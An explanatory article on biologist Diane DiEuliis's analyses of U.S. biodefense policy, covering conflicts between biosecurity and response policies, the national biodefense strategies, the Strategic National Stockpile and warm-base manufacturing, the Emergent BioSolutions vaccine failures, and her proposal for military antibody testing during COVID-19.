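# Diane DiEuliis on U.S. biodefense strategy, preparedness and the lessons of COVID-19

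## Who is Diane DiEuliis, and what did she find wrong with U.S. biodefense before COVID-19?

Diane DiEuliis is an American biologist and former government official who works on biodefense, the measures a country takes to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from biological threats, whether natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks. She studied the subject for years at the National Defense University (NDU), where the U.S. military educates senior officers and officials, and she has written, mostly with co-authors, about how the United States should prepare for these threats.

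She started out in neuroscience and managed a portfolio of research on neurodegenerative disease at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. She then worked on biodefense policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under more than one president. Next she joined the health department's office for emergency preparedness, known as ASPR, as deputy director for policy, and was for a time acting deputy assistant secretary. Her work there included carrying out the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the 2006 law that created the office. She also worked on the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, a group of agencies that jointly decides which medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests against biological and similar threats) the government should develop and buy. She later joined NDU,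 whose Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) now lists her as an expert consultant and a former Distinguished Research Fellow.

DiEuliis had helped run the system she later criticised, and that inside experience gives her criticism some weight. It is also a reason for a little care, because people who have spent years getting agencies to work together may be quick to see poor coordination as the main problem.

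### Who does what

No single agency runs U.S. biodefense. A doctor is usually the first to notice an outbreak, followed by a local or state health department. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease across the country, and its laboratories identify what local ones cannot. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which tests, drugs and vaccines may be sold, and in an emergency it can authorise products it has not yet approved. NIH funds much of the underlying research. ASPR plans for emergencies and works with manufacturers on countermeasures. All four belong to the federal health department, which also keeps the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of drugs and medical supplies.

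The Defense Department protects its own forces first. It has a separate research programme on chemical and biological defence, and it helps civilian agencies when they ask. The FBI investigates suspected attacks, and the Department of Agriculture deals with diseases of crops and livestock. The White House oversees them all. Its National Security Council staff can set priorities, settle disputes between departments and press them over their budgets, but does not itself run laboratories or distribute vaccines.

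Each of these bodies works under its own laws, directives and regulations, which presidents and Congresses have added over decades, often in response to the latest scare. DiEuliis and her colleagues wanted to know how those policies affected one another.

### Two sets of policies

In June 2018, as the White House was finishing its first National Biodefense Strategy, NDU published *Roadmap for Implementing Biosecurity and Biodefense Policy in the United States* (2018), a report by DiEuliis, Kavita Berger, Corey Meyer and Venkat Rao. The U.S. Air Force Academy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for the project. Its starting point was that, despite all the government's activity on biological threats, nobody had systematically evaluated the existing policies to see where they left gaps and how agencies might fill them.

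Three pieces of work support the report's recommendations. The authors analysed U.S. policy on biological threats as one system and reviewed methods for judging whether an agency has implemented a policy successfully. They also used historical cases to develop a way to assess opportunity costs, meaning the useful work that scientists or agencies give up because of a security requirement.

DiEuliis, Rao and colleagues (2019) published the main findings the next spring in the journal *Health Security*. They described their paper, *Biodefense Policy Analysis*, as the first systems-based analysis of the field. Earlier studies had mostly examined one issue at a time. Someone studying laboratory security, for example, would ask whether the rules made laboratories more secure, but might never ask how they affected vaccine research. DiEuliis and her co-authors examined how policies affect each other,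 including unintended effects, good or bad.

They found "a striking bifurcation" between two bodies of policy. The first, which they call biosecurity, aims to stop people from stealing, diverting or deliberately misusing biological materials and knowledge. The second builds the ability to assess, detect, monitor and respond to threats, and to attribute them (to establish where an outbreak came from and who, if anyone, caused it). They call this biodefense, using the word more narrowly than the White House does. Policies with the same purpose could reinforce each other, but a policy against misuse could conflict with one for detection and response, keeping both from fully achieving their aims.

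In an epidemic, for example, hospitals and laboratories collect thousands of patient samples, some containing live virus. People whose job is to prevent misuse see these as dangerous material in badly guarded freezers. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2018) warns that, without proper security, such samples could help someone develop a biological weapon. The obvious remedy is to make theft harder by destroying the samples or moving them to a few guarded laboratories whose staff have passed background checks.

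The samples in those freezers are also needed for detection and response. Companies developing diagnostic tests need real samples to check them against, and investigators tracing the next outbreak need old strains to compare with the new one. In a 2016 article with Kirk Johnson, Stephen Morse and David Schindel, DiEuliis argued that specimen collections should have a much bigger role in infectious disease research and response. If fewer people hold fewer samples, tests may come more slowly and attribution becomes harder. The officials who tightened security would have no particular reason to notice, because these problems affect somebody else's programme.

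Defensive research can also add to the danger. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the government spent heavily on this research, and many more people began working with dangerous pathogens. Each of them is a possible source of an accident or a theft. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory, though some scientists still dispute this.

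Policies with a common purpose work better together. For example, good disease surveillance gives officials time to move supplies out of a stockpile, and the stockpile makes the early warning useful. On the security side, federal regulators keep a list of especially dangerous pathogens, called select agents, which laboratories may hold only if they register. The government could draw on that list when it later advised companies that sell synthetic DNA on which orders to check.

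The paper's other main criticism was that U.S. policy dealt mostly with pathogens and toxins, and much less with rapidly changing biotechnologies, which might strengthen the country's defences or create new dangers. A rule based on a list works well against somebody who tries to buy anthrax, but less well against an engineered organism that isn't on the list. It also does nothing to put a new technique to defensive use. DiEuliis and her co-authors proposed changes to capture the benefits of new science while limiting the risks.

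In a separate study from the same period, *Mapping stakeholders and policies in response to deliberate biological events*, Katz, Graeden and colleagues (2018) found a different kind of gap. They imagined an attack, followed the resulting epidemic along its timeline, and noted which international policies would apply and who had a role under each. No policy or organisation's mandate covered leading the response. The study concerns international arrangements, so it does not confirm the findings about U.S. policy. It does show that a scenario can help identify who would be in charge, whereas DiEuliis and her colleagues examined how policies affect each other.

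### A single strategy, and a case against it

President Trump released the National Biodefense Strategy on 18 September 2018 (American Hospital Association, *Administration unveils biodefense strategy*, 2018). It covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats in one plan, which the White House presented as the government's first "single coordinated effort" across all of biodefense. Its five goals are risk awareness, prevention, preparedness, rapid response and recovery.

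On paper, this partly addressed the criticism in the *Roadmap*. The text groups infectious disease control, laboratory safety and the fight against bioterrorism under the goal of prevention. It commits the government both to preventing the misuse of science and to promoting its legitimate use, but gives no rule for cases where those two commitments conflict.

The National Security Advisor led on policy, and the health secretary led on carrying it out, as chair of a Biodefense Steering Committee. The other members were the secretaries of state, defense, agriculture, veterans affairs and homeland security, the attorney general and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The committee was to send its recommendations to departments in time for the yearly budget round. This gave it some influence over spending, but the health secretary could not order the Defense Department to spend its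 money differently.

Albert Mauroni, a defence analyst who has long written on weapons of mass destruction, thinks the single strategy was itself a mistake. In *BIOCRISIS* (2022), he argues that it has done little to improve matters because of poor terminology, a lack of leadership, and the government's failure to assess its own programmes. He divides the field into disease prevention, response to bioterrorism, military biodefense, "biosurety" (keeping dangerous agents in official laboratories safe and in trustworthy hands), and the protection of agriculture and food. He thinks a lead agency should run each area as a separate portfolio, with clear, achievable objectives and a yearly assessment against them.

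The terminology matters because if "biodefense" covers everything from a flu season to an anthrax attack on troops, an agency can report progress on it without anyone knowing what has improved. Mauroni would rather make the health department responsible for outbreaks and the Defense Department responsible for protecting its forces.

In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, published in September 2026, Mauroni (2026) attacked an agreement that lets NIH pay the Defense Department to develop countermeasures for pandemic influenza and newly emerging diseases as well as for weapons. Press reports had put the original plan at $1.9 billion, but the final figure was $700 million. Mauroni sees no good reason for the agreement, because the health department has plenty of ways to do this research itself and the two departments already had an agreement on working together. A defender could answer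 that departments coordinate by sharing the spending on shared problems. It is hard to say who is right when "biodefense" covers both departments' work.

### The 2022 revision and what became of it

The Biden administration revised the strategy after the pandemic. It released the new version on 18 October 2022 and asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022). HDIAC's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan*, a catalogue entry from a Defense Department information centre, gives the strategy's new, longer title, which adds pandemic preparedness and global health security.

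A presidential memorandum issued with the strategy gave the National Security Advisor oversight of coordination across the agencies. According to HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*, it also required departments to prioritise biodefense in their budgets and practise their response to a biological incident, and it directed the intelligence agencies to track changes in the threats. These duties are more definite than committee membership. Congress had also set up a separate White House office for pandemic policy, so one White House staff now handled pandemics and another handled the rest of biodefense.

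The 2022 document was still the latest strategy in September 2026, when the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* called for a new one, and no successor appears to have been published by early December. But most of the people who were supposed to lead it have left. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that departures in the summer of 2025 left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense. Up to thirty White House staff had worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. Since the cuts, at times no official has worked exclusively on biosecurity.

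The Trump administration moved pandemic work into the National Security Council, where the other biodefense staff already were, ending a division that had made little sense. The Atlantic Council does not treat this reorganisation as bad in itself, but too few people remain to do the combined job. There are some signs of renewed interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

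### How much the systems analysis can settle

Specialists still disagree about whether to consolidate biodefense or divide it more clearly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) argues for consolidation. It says that the present system cannot detect or respond to certain kinds of threat, that piecemeal reform will not fix it, and that the country needs a dedicated institution. A March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leaned the other way, and its conclusions included a need for different strategies for different sectors instead of a single one (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, *Biosecurity 2026*). But the two positions are closer than they sound, because participants in one of the workshop's sessions also broadly agreed that the agencies must coordinate better.

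DiEuliis and Mauroni both complain that the government does not check whether its programmes work, but they differ over side effects. Suppose an agency in charge of laboratory security has a yearly objective of cutting the number of places that hold dangerous pathogens. It succeeds and gets a good mark. Two years later, another agency misses its target for new diagnostic tests, partly because the developers could not get samples. Under separate portfolios, the second agency takes the blame and nobody connects the two events. Officials can use the analysis by DiEuliis and her colleagues to see where to look for such a connection before they write the objective.

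Mauroni would presumably reply that an all-embracing strategy is worse, because it gives nobody a specific target to meet. Which of them is right depends on how large the side effects are. A map of relationships between policies can show that a security rule conflicts with a testing programme, but not whether the rule delays a test by a week or by two years. That has to be measured, and the historical cases in the *Roadmap* were a step towards a method for doing so. The map also cannot show how the country would have fared under another arrangement. That would require comparing results over time against objectives clear enough to check, which Mauroni complained were missing.

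## What did she conclude from COVID-19 about testing, data and medical supplies?

Less than two years after the *Roadmap* came out, COVID-19 strained the system that DiEuliis had criticised. NDU published *Beyond 1918* on 27 April 2020, when most of the country was still under orders to stay at home. She wrote it with Peter Emanuel, an Army bioengineer; Alexander Titus, the founder of Bioeconomy.xyz; and James Giordano, who runs a neuroethics programme at Georgetown University. They thought the country was responding to COVID-19 as if it were the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed about 675,000 Americans.

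They called quarantines and curfews critical but complained that newer tools were arriving late or not at all. Earlier that month, in *Modernizing biotechnology for the fight against COVID-19* (2020), DiEuliis, Titus and Michelle Rozo had listed what responding to an outbreak requires: tests to find and track the disease, treatments and vaccines, and the ability to manufacture all of these at scale. *Beyond 1918* looks at where the country fell short on testing, computing, supplies and health data.

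### Tests, computers and health data

CDC designed its own COVID-19 test and sent kits to public health laboratories in early February 2020, but many could not get it to work because of a faulty component. Until the end of that month, FDA's emergency rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests. DiEuliis and her co-authors concluded that the country would have to reconsider its reliance on CDC as the central source of tests. By late April FDA had authorised dozens of tests, many from small companies that engineer living cells. The skill to make tests already existed, but nobody had arranged in advance to use it.

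The authors' hopes for other tests were less well founded. They hoped that antibody tests, which can reveal a past infection in somebody who never felt ill, would identify people who could safely work among the infected. But antibodies proved an unreliable sign of protection, because immunity faded and later variants reinfected many people. The authors also thought that reading patients' genes might show who was especially vulnerable. Researchers did find genes that raise the risk of severe illness, but age remained a much better guide.

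DiEuliis and her colleagues complained that researchers started using artificial intelligence to pick out drugs that might work against the virus only two months into the outbreak. They wanted this work done in advance for the pathogens that most worry specialists, so that a list of candidate drugs would be ready when one of them began to spread. They also wanted better forecasts, because officials were making decisions from counts of confirmed cases and deaths, with little information on how people were behaving or where the most vulnerable lived.

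Judging by the arthritis drug baricitinib, a list of possible treatments drawn up before the pandemic would have saved a few weeks. BenevolentAI, a London company, used AI to identify baricitinib as a possible COVID-19 treatment by early February 2020, sooner than the essay's timetable would suggest. FDA authorised it for emergency use in November, after a large trial, and fully approved it for hospitalised adults in 2022. Because testing took most of a year and the search only a few weeks, saving months would also have required a trial ready to enrol patients. AI is far more capable now, which shortens the search further and makes trials and manufacturing a larger share of the delay.

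DiEuliis and her co-authors also saw promise in digital health, meaning remote consultations, wearable monitors and the data they produce. Forecasters had to rely on emergency-room visits and reports of flu-like symptoms, which arrive late and miss many cases. Wearable devices could record what is normal for a person or a town and reveal changes sooner, especially if doctors could combine the readings with genetic data and medical histories. None of this was ready to be used nationally in 2020.

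People could also lose jobs or insurance because of such data. The authors therefore proposed a medical information non-discrimination act, modelled on the 2008 law that stops employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. The act would not decide who may collect the data or whether the government or a company should keep it, and the essay leaves those questions open.

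A national system of this kind also depends on agencies sharing what they know, and the authors complained that agencies did not. They said a worldwide network for spotting outbreaks would need more cooperation than yet existed within the federal government or with other countries. DiEuliis had found much the same problem before the pandemic.

The last problem was supplies. Hospitals and manufacturers had saved on storage by ordering goods to arrive shortly before they were needed. This just-in-time system works well in normal conditions but fails when every country needs the same masks at once. Some American companies improvised. A parachute maker could switch to masks and a clothing firm to gowns, while others used 3D printers to make ventilator parts or found ways to sterilise used equipment. DiEuliis and her colleagues took this as a sign that American industry could permanently support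 more resilient supply chains, though they could not determine the cost from a few weeks of improvisation.

### What the stockpile was for

DiEuliis returned to the subject of supplies in August 2021 with *Taking Stock of the National Stockpile*, written with Patrick Terrell, the deputy director of NDU's centre for the study of weapons of mass destruction. The paper begins by explaining that the Strategic National Stockpile was never designed to supply everyone, although many Americans first heard of it in 2020, when they learned that it might not hold enough to do so. Its founders meant it mainly to hold medicines that drug companies would otherwise have no reason to make, to protect against attacks with anthrax, nerve agents and similar weapons. They also meant it to equip temporary field hospitals and to back up the states' own reserves for a short time.

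Spending followed that purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), about three-quarters of countermeasure spending between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19, went to smallpox and anthrax. The 2009 influenza pandemic had used up much of the mask reserve, and the health department repeatedly chose to buy other things instead of replenishing it. Even a fully restocked reserve would probably have run short in 2020, because its managers had never planned for a long emergency in every state at once.

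The decision-making was also poor. The National Academies' *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021) examined the interagency group that advises on what to buy, which DiEuliis had worked on at the health department. The reviewers found much confusion about the group's mission and responsibilities. Since 2016, it had not carried out the yearly stockpile review that the law requires. They called for an independent inquiry into the root causes of the stockpile's failures, and for targets that outsiders could use to measure the group's work.

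The Academies' news release, *HHS's Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Should Be Re-envisioned Post-COVID-19* (2021), says the missing reviews hampered the early response to the pandemic. They may well have, but the masks ran down in 2009, and nobody replaced them despite several years of reviews after that. Even when a review identifies a gap, somebody has to give up another purchase to fill it.

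Finished medicines also expire. Geoff Hollett and Jennie Jarrett write in *How Should Resources From National Stockpiles Be Managed?* (2024) that the stockpile had about 65,000 doses of Jynneos, the preferred vaccine for mpox, when that relative of smallpox reached the United States in 2022. It had once held many millions of doses, but some 28 million had expired in 2017.

In 2020 the government made up the shortfall by buying abroad, drawing on the Defense Department's reserves and using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. DiEuliis and Terrell accept that this worked but do not want to depend on it again, because foreign governments could cut off supplies and the armed forces might need their reserves.

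### A reserve of production

They propose instead keeping some of the reserve as a warm base, production capacity that runs at a low level and can expand quickly. The government would still keep warehouses of finished drugs. It would also identify which raw materials ran short in the pandemic and look for American companies that could supply them through biomanufacturing, which uses living cells or their components to make products. It would sign contracts with these companies in advance, and each would keep a minimum stock at all times and increase its output in an emergency.

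Raw materials have an advantage over finished products because officials do not have to guess the next disease correctly. A company might use the same enzymes in its ordinary business that a vaccine maker needs in a crisis, and resin can be made into syringes or breathing tubes. Some of the materials would need little storage because the stockpile could freeze the organisms that produce them and grow more when needed.

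DiEuliis and Terrell also think that many producers could expand more easily than one. If a single company makes 1,000 litres of an enzyme a month and the country suddenly needs 100,000, the company would have to increase its output a hundredfold. It would need new buildings and staff, and would probably make mistakes. Twenty companies of the same size could reach 100,000 litres if each made five times as much as usual, and a contaminated batch at one of them would put only a twentieth of the supply at risk.

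This calculation slightly overstates the extra supply. The twenty companies were already making 20,000 litres for their ordinary customers, so only 80,000 litres are new. If those customers still need their supply, each company has to make six times its usual amount to provide 100,000 litres for the emergency. All twenty may also buy their filters or chemicals from the same supplier, so a problem there could stop them all at once.

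DiEuliis and Terrell would apply the same thinking to vaccines. Laboratories around the world regularly sequence the genomes of circulating pathogens. The stockpile could use that information to prepare and freeze prototypes of mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for the body to make a harmless piece of the pathogen. When a related disease appeared, manufacturers would adapt a prototype instead of developing a vaccine from scratch.

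Design did not hold up the COVID-19 vaccines, however. Moderna and NIH designed theirs within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and FDA authorised it that December. Storing designs alone would therefore save very little time. The bank would be much more useful if companies had already tested the prototypes in early safety trials and worked out how to mass-produce them, but that costs far more than freezing them.

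### The reserve factories

The government had already tried to keep factories in reserve. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up three centres to develop countermeasures and, in an influenza pandemic, to produce at least 50 million doses of vaccine within four months. Emergent BioSolutions ran one of them, in Baltimore. HHS planned to invest about $163 million in it over eight years, according to a department fact sheet (HHS, 2012).

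Hardly anyone used the centres. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on their use in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). In 2018 an internal team found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. Before the pandemic the government spent an average of about $4 million a year on production work at the centres. Officials told GAO that keeping one plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year.

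Private customers could have filled the gap, but they were wary of a plant where the government might displace them in an emergency. The sites also had no record of making approved countermeasures. BARDA, the part of ASPR that funds countermeasure development, avoided officially declaring sites ready for some of their work, because it would then have owed them fees it could not afford.

When the pandemic came, the government reserved Emergent's capacity for COVID-19 vaccines. Staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021) that the fee was $27 million a month, payable even if the plant made nothing. In June 2020 an adviser to the federal vaccine programme warned that the plant had concentrated on research and development for more than eight years and that its staffing plans looked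 inadequate. Emergent began making vaccine substance for AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson in the same building. Early in 2021 it contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The company later told FDA that the work had strained its equipment as the plant "operated at full capacity for the first time".

Production stopped from April to July 2021. The health department ended the contract that November after paying $330 million, according to the Select Subcommittee's report, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The FDA released more than 180 million doses made before the stoppage. But by August 2022 the subcommittee put the number of doses wasted through poor quality at over 525 million, including 135 million made after the plant had supposedly corrected its faults.

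Idleness explains much of this, but not all of it. Emergent's head of manufacturing had warned senior executives for years about poor quality systems. Employees removed warning tags from suspect batches shortly before an FDA visit in February 2021. Democratic staff wrote the subcommittee's reports while investigating a contract that the Trump administration had awarded, and the tone reflects that. But the reports rely heavily on the company's own emails, and GAO also reported the lack of practice.

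DiEuliis and Terrell do not discuss Emergent, but the case supports their preference for companies with a regular business. Workers who run a production line every day get the practice that Emergent's staff lacked. The case also suggests that the government has to pay for a warm base every year, even when there is no emergency. The government had built a warm base but did not keep it ready, providing $4 million when one plant needed at least $30 million.

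Two of the old difficulties would remain under the new scheme. A company that promises its capacity to the government may have to let down its regular customers in a crisis, and will want payment for that risk. The government would also need staff to negotiate the contracts and inspect the plants. In April 2022 health officials told GAO that they had half the contracting staff they needed for their existing work. A network of twenty suppliers would need more staff than a programme with three sites.

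A network of raw-material producers would not have replaced Emergent either. A plant that brews industrial enzymes cannot simply start making sterile vaccine, so the country would still need specialised factories, and their workers would need practice. In a separate report, GAO suggested that manufacturers could keep such capacity in use by making prototype vaccines against high-priority pathogens. This would combine two of the ideas in *Taking Stock* and fix a weakness in each, since the workers would get regular experience and the prototypes would come with a tested manufacturing process.

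The health department has replaced the three centres with a consortium of manufacturers called BioMaP. GAO had recommended a proper system for managing the new programme's risks, and it closed that recommendation after BARDA supplied evidence of one in September 2025 and May 2026. This improves the programme's management, but nobody will know whether the consortium's plants can expand quickly until they try, preferably in an exercise.

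### Would biological substitutes work?

*Taking Stock* is least convincing on plastics. DiEuliis and Terrell suggest that American biomanufacturers could produce materials such as polypropylene for syringes and nitrile butadiene rubber for gloves, but they give no costs. Petrochemical plants make polypropylene very cheaply and in enormous quantities, so without a subsidy, a biological version would have to compete with it in ordinary years for companies to keep making it. The research they cite on bio-based resins concerns epoxy, a different material.

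Approval could also take time. If a manufacturer changes the plastic in a syringe, it has to show that the new material is safe and does not react with the drug inside, and it may need FDA clearance. It could do this before an emergency, but only for particular products from particular suppliers, which would remove some of the flexibility that makes raw materials attractive.

Shortages can occur even when raw materials are available. In 2020 mask makers ran short of the fine melt-blown fabric used as a filter. Polypropylene, the raw material, was available, but there were too few machines to turn it into fabric. The survey of pandemic shortages that DiEuliis and Terrell propose as a starting point would help identify such problems if it covered machines and skilled workers as well as materials.

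Hollett and Jarrett object more broadly to making supplies on demand. They doubt that the government could keep several sites ready to make sterile medicines at short notice, and they expect disputes over who owns the designs. They also think stocks of ingredients would probably have the same problems as stocks of finished products. Their doubt about the sites applies less to DiEuliis and Terrell, who would use working companies instead of government factories. Their point about ingredients depends on whether anyone else wants to buy them.

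The stockpile has some experience of this through vendor-managed inventory, in which it pays a supplier to hold extra stock and the supplier sells the older goods to ordinary customers before they expire. The Congressional Research Service notes that this needs a large enough commercial market, and that for some antibiotics the amount wanted for the stockpile was more than suppliers could expect to sell. The health department ended all these contracts in 2017, saying that they were not cost-effective or did not meet its other goals, and brought some back during the pandemic. The arrangement might work well for a common enzyme or resin, but a treatment for anthrax has almost no other buyers, so the government will have to keep storing it and discarding it when it expires.

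Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity would extend the warm base beyond medicine. In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, published by rebuilding.tech, they propose that the government consider investing in standby industrial capacity for technologies that work against many pathogens, such as better respirators and air filtration. They also note that Project BioShield, a fund that buys countermeasures with little commercial market, can by law buy only those against threats on an official list, which the government has been slow to update. That rule makes it hard to use the fund for a reserve meant for unexpected diseases.

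### Money in 2025 and 2026

Congress has increased the stockpile's budget. It was $705 million in 2020, and figures from ASPR (2026) show it rising from $980 million in the 2025 fiscal year to $1 billion in 2026. Project BioShield's budget rose from $825 million to $850 million. But each new product has to be stored and eventually replaced, so a larger budget does not necessarily leave more for new ideas. In December 2019 the health department expected to need $1.04 billion in 2022 for anthrax and smallpox alone.

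The president requested $3.3 billion for all of ASPR for 2027, $355 million less than the year before, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. But federal health agencies estimate that BARDA alone needs $33.2 billion over three years, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. BARDA will get $5.3 billion if funding stays at its 2026 level.

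Parts of current policy come close to what DiEuliis and Terrell wanted. ASPR's 2027 budget plan supports making critical supplies in the United States and continues filling a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give drugs their effect. These ingredients are from an earlier stage of production than finished pills, but the reserve is still a stockpile and will run out if an emergency lasts longer than its planners expected.

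The government has moved away from their proposal on mRNA vaccines. The Biden administration requested $47 million for 2024 to support the technology and help keep manufacturing capacity ready. In August 2025, the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although it let some late-stage contracts finish. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that other types deserved the money. mRNA vaccines do prevent infection less well than they prevent severe illness, and their protection fades. But much of their value for a stockpile is that manufacturers can quickly change them to match a new virus, and Kennedy did not address this in his argument.

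## What should the Defense Department do in a pandemic?

When COVID-19 arrived, the Defense Department had to help civilian agencies while keeping its own forces fit to fight. In *Ready or Not*, DiEuliis and Junor (2020) looked for a way to protect readiness, the ability of military units to carry out their missions when called on. Laura Junor was then director of INSS and had earlier been a senior Pentagon official for personnel and readiness. NDU published their essay on 10 April 2020, about two weeks after an outbreak forced an aircraft carrier into port.

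The virus spread unnoticed among the crew of the carrier, the USS Theodore Roosevelt, for about two weeks after a stop in Da Nang, Vietnam. The ship then made an emergency stop in Guam. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Battle Rattle* (2025), 1,271 of the 4,779 crew members tested positive and one died. The ship was out of service for 70 days, and the quarantine cost about $43 million.

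DiEuliis and Junor did not expect many service members to become seriously ill, because most are young and healthy. But troops work in close teams, often in cramped spaces, and a unit full of mildly sick people cannot do its job. The services had already cancelled exercises, stopped most travel for 60 days and held back new recruits. Commanders could see who was sick, but not who was carrying the virus without symptoms or who had recovered.

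The essay proposed giving everyone in the armed forces a rapid antibody test. Anyone with antibodies would get a readiness "green light". On the Roosevelt, sailors with the green light could have stayed aboard, cleaned the ship and continued the mission while the others went ashore. Commanders could also have picked immune leaders for critical units, including units on their way to help civilians. DiEuliis and Junor thought the military could carry out this plan faster than the rest of the country because all its active-duty members belong to one health system.

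### How many of the positive results would be right?

Even a fairly accurate antibody test can give many wrong results when few people have had the disease. For example, a crew of 5,000 might take a test with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, which gives a positive result to 95 percent of the people who have had the virus and a negative result to 95 percent of those who have not. The maker of the first antibody test that the FDA authorised reported similar accuracy.

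| | If 5% have had the virus | If 27% have had the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Sailors who have had it | 250 | 1,350 |
| Sailors who have not | 4,750 | 3,650 |
| Correct positive results | about 238 | about 1,283 |
| False positive results | about 238 | about 183 |
| Share of positive results that are false | half | about one in eight |

The second column roughly matches the rate on the Roosevelt, where 27 percent of the crew tested positive. A false positive is the dangerous mistake here, because a commander would send an unprotected sailor to work among the infected.

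Past infection was much less common in most units than on the Roosevelt. *SARS-CoV-2 Seropositivity among US Marine Recruits Attending Basic Training, United States* (Letizia, Ge and colleagues, 2021) found antibodies in 9 percent of recruits. At that rate, about a third of the positive results in the illustration would be false. The hospital ship Comfort went to New York in March 2020 to relieve the city's hospitals. *SARS-CoV-2 Infections Among Military Personnel Deployed on the USNS COMFORT* found that only 13 of 432 crew members, or 3 percent, had caught the virus. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the positive results would be false.

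Retesting the positives with a different test would remove many of the false ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the false share in the 5 percent case falls from half to one in twenty. CDC recommended this approach in May 2020. But with 3 percent infected, even a perfect test would find only 150 immune sailors in a crew of 5,000, far too few to run a carrier. A commander would have a large immune group only after an outbreak had spread through the ship.

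### Did antibodies mean safety?

CDC and the Navy tested 382 volunteers from the Roosevelt's crew in late April 2020. *SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Serologic Responses* (Payne, Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues, 2020) reported that 60 percent had antibodies. Of those, 59 percent had neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells in the laboratory. Payne and colleagues considered this a promising sign of at least short-term immunity, though the volunteers may not have been typical of the crew. Nearly a fifth of the infected volunteers had noticed no symptoms, so DiEuliis and Junor were right that commanders could not find every infected sailor by looking for sick people.

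Another result is a problem for the green light. Just over half of the sailors with antibodies who had nasal swabs (88 of 171) still tested positive for the virus. Swabs can pick up harmless remnants of the virus after a person has stopped being infectious, so many of the 88 were probably no danger, but a commander could not have identified them from an antibody test. DiEuliis and Junor had assumed that recovered people would no longer test positive. Their plan needed a swab as well as a blood test, and probably a waiting period.

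Antibodies also typically appear only a week or two after symptoms begin, so many infected sailors would not yet have had them when the ship reached Guam. The tests would have been more useful a month later, when they might have helped the Navy get the ship back to sea sooner.

The best evidence on reinfection comes from a study of more than 3,000 Marines by Andrew Letizia and colleagues, described in Mount Sinai's *Past COVID-19 Infection Does Not Fully Protect Young People Against Reinfection* (2021). Over six weeks, recruits who began with antibodies caught the virus at a rate of 1.1 cases per person-year, compared with 6.2 for recruits without them. SPS's *SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity and subsequent infection risk in healthy young adults*, a commentary for British health staff, puts the first group's risk at about one-fifth of the second's. Stuart Sealfon of Mount Sinai, one of the researchers,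 nevertheless called reinfection common in healthy young adults.

The amount and type of antibody mattered too. Among recruits who already had antibodies, 83 percent of those who stayed uninfected had higher levels of neutralising antibodies at the start, compared with 32 percent of those who caught the virus again, according to a summary from the University of Washington. A rapid yes-or-no test would not show that difference.

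The protection lasted for a while. *Antibody Responses to SARS-CoV-2 Following an Outbreak Among Marine Recruits* found that antibody levels fell between six and ten weeks after an outbreak, but the blood samples tested could still neutralise the virus. The study was done before the later variants appeared.

The proposal was a sensible way to assign dangerous jobs, because a commander who has to send somebody to clean an infected ship is better off choosing people with a fifth of the usual risk. But DiEuliis and Junor also wrote that the test would identify people "no longer at risk", which was wrong. In its May 2020 guidance, CDC told employers not to use antibody results to decide who could return to work, and a year later FDA advised against using them to judge anyone's immunity.

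Other measures could protect the many more people who had not yet caught the virus. DiEuliis and Junor thought most military jobs unsuited to social distancing, but it may have helped on the Roosevelt, where 55 percent of the volunteers who said they had kept their distance caught the virus, compared with 70 percent of the others. Among those who said they had worn face coverings, 56 percent caught it, compared with 81 percent of the others. The true effects could be smaller, because people do not always report their behaviour accurately and careful people may differ in other ways. The Navy also kept the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts at sea for months longer than planned to avoid infection. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group made up largely of former officials and members of Congress, now wants the military to study how pathogens spread indoors on its bases and ships.

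### Helping civilians

Three years later, DiEuliis returned to the military's role in a pandemic with James Giordano, one of her co-authors on *Beyond 1918*. DiEuliis and Giordano (2023) argued in *Responding to Future Pandemics* that COVID-19 had shown that the department could not sustain its own mission while meeting expectations that it would help with civilian public health. They discussed the article on a U.S. Army War College podcast (2023).

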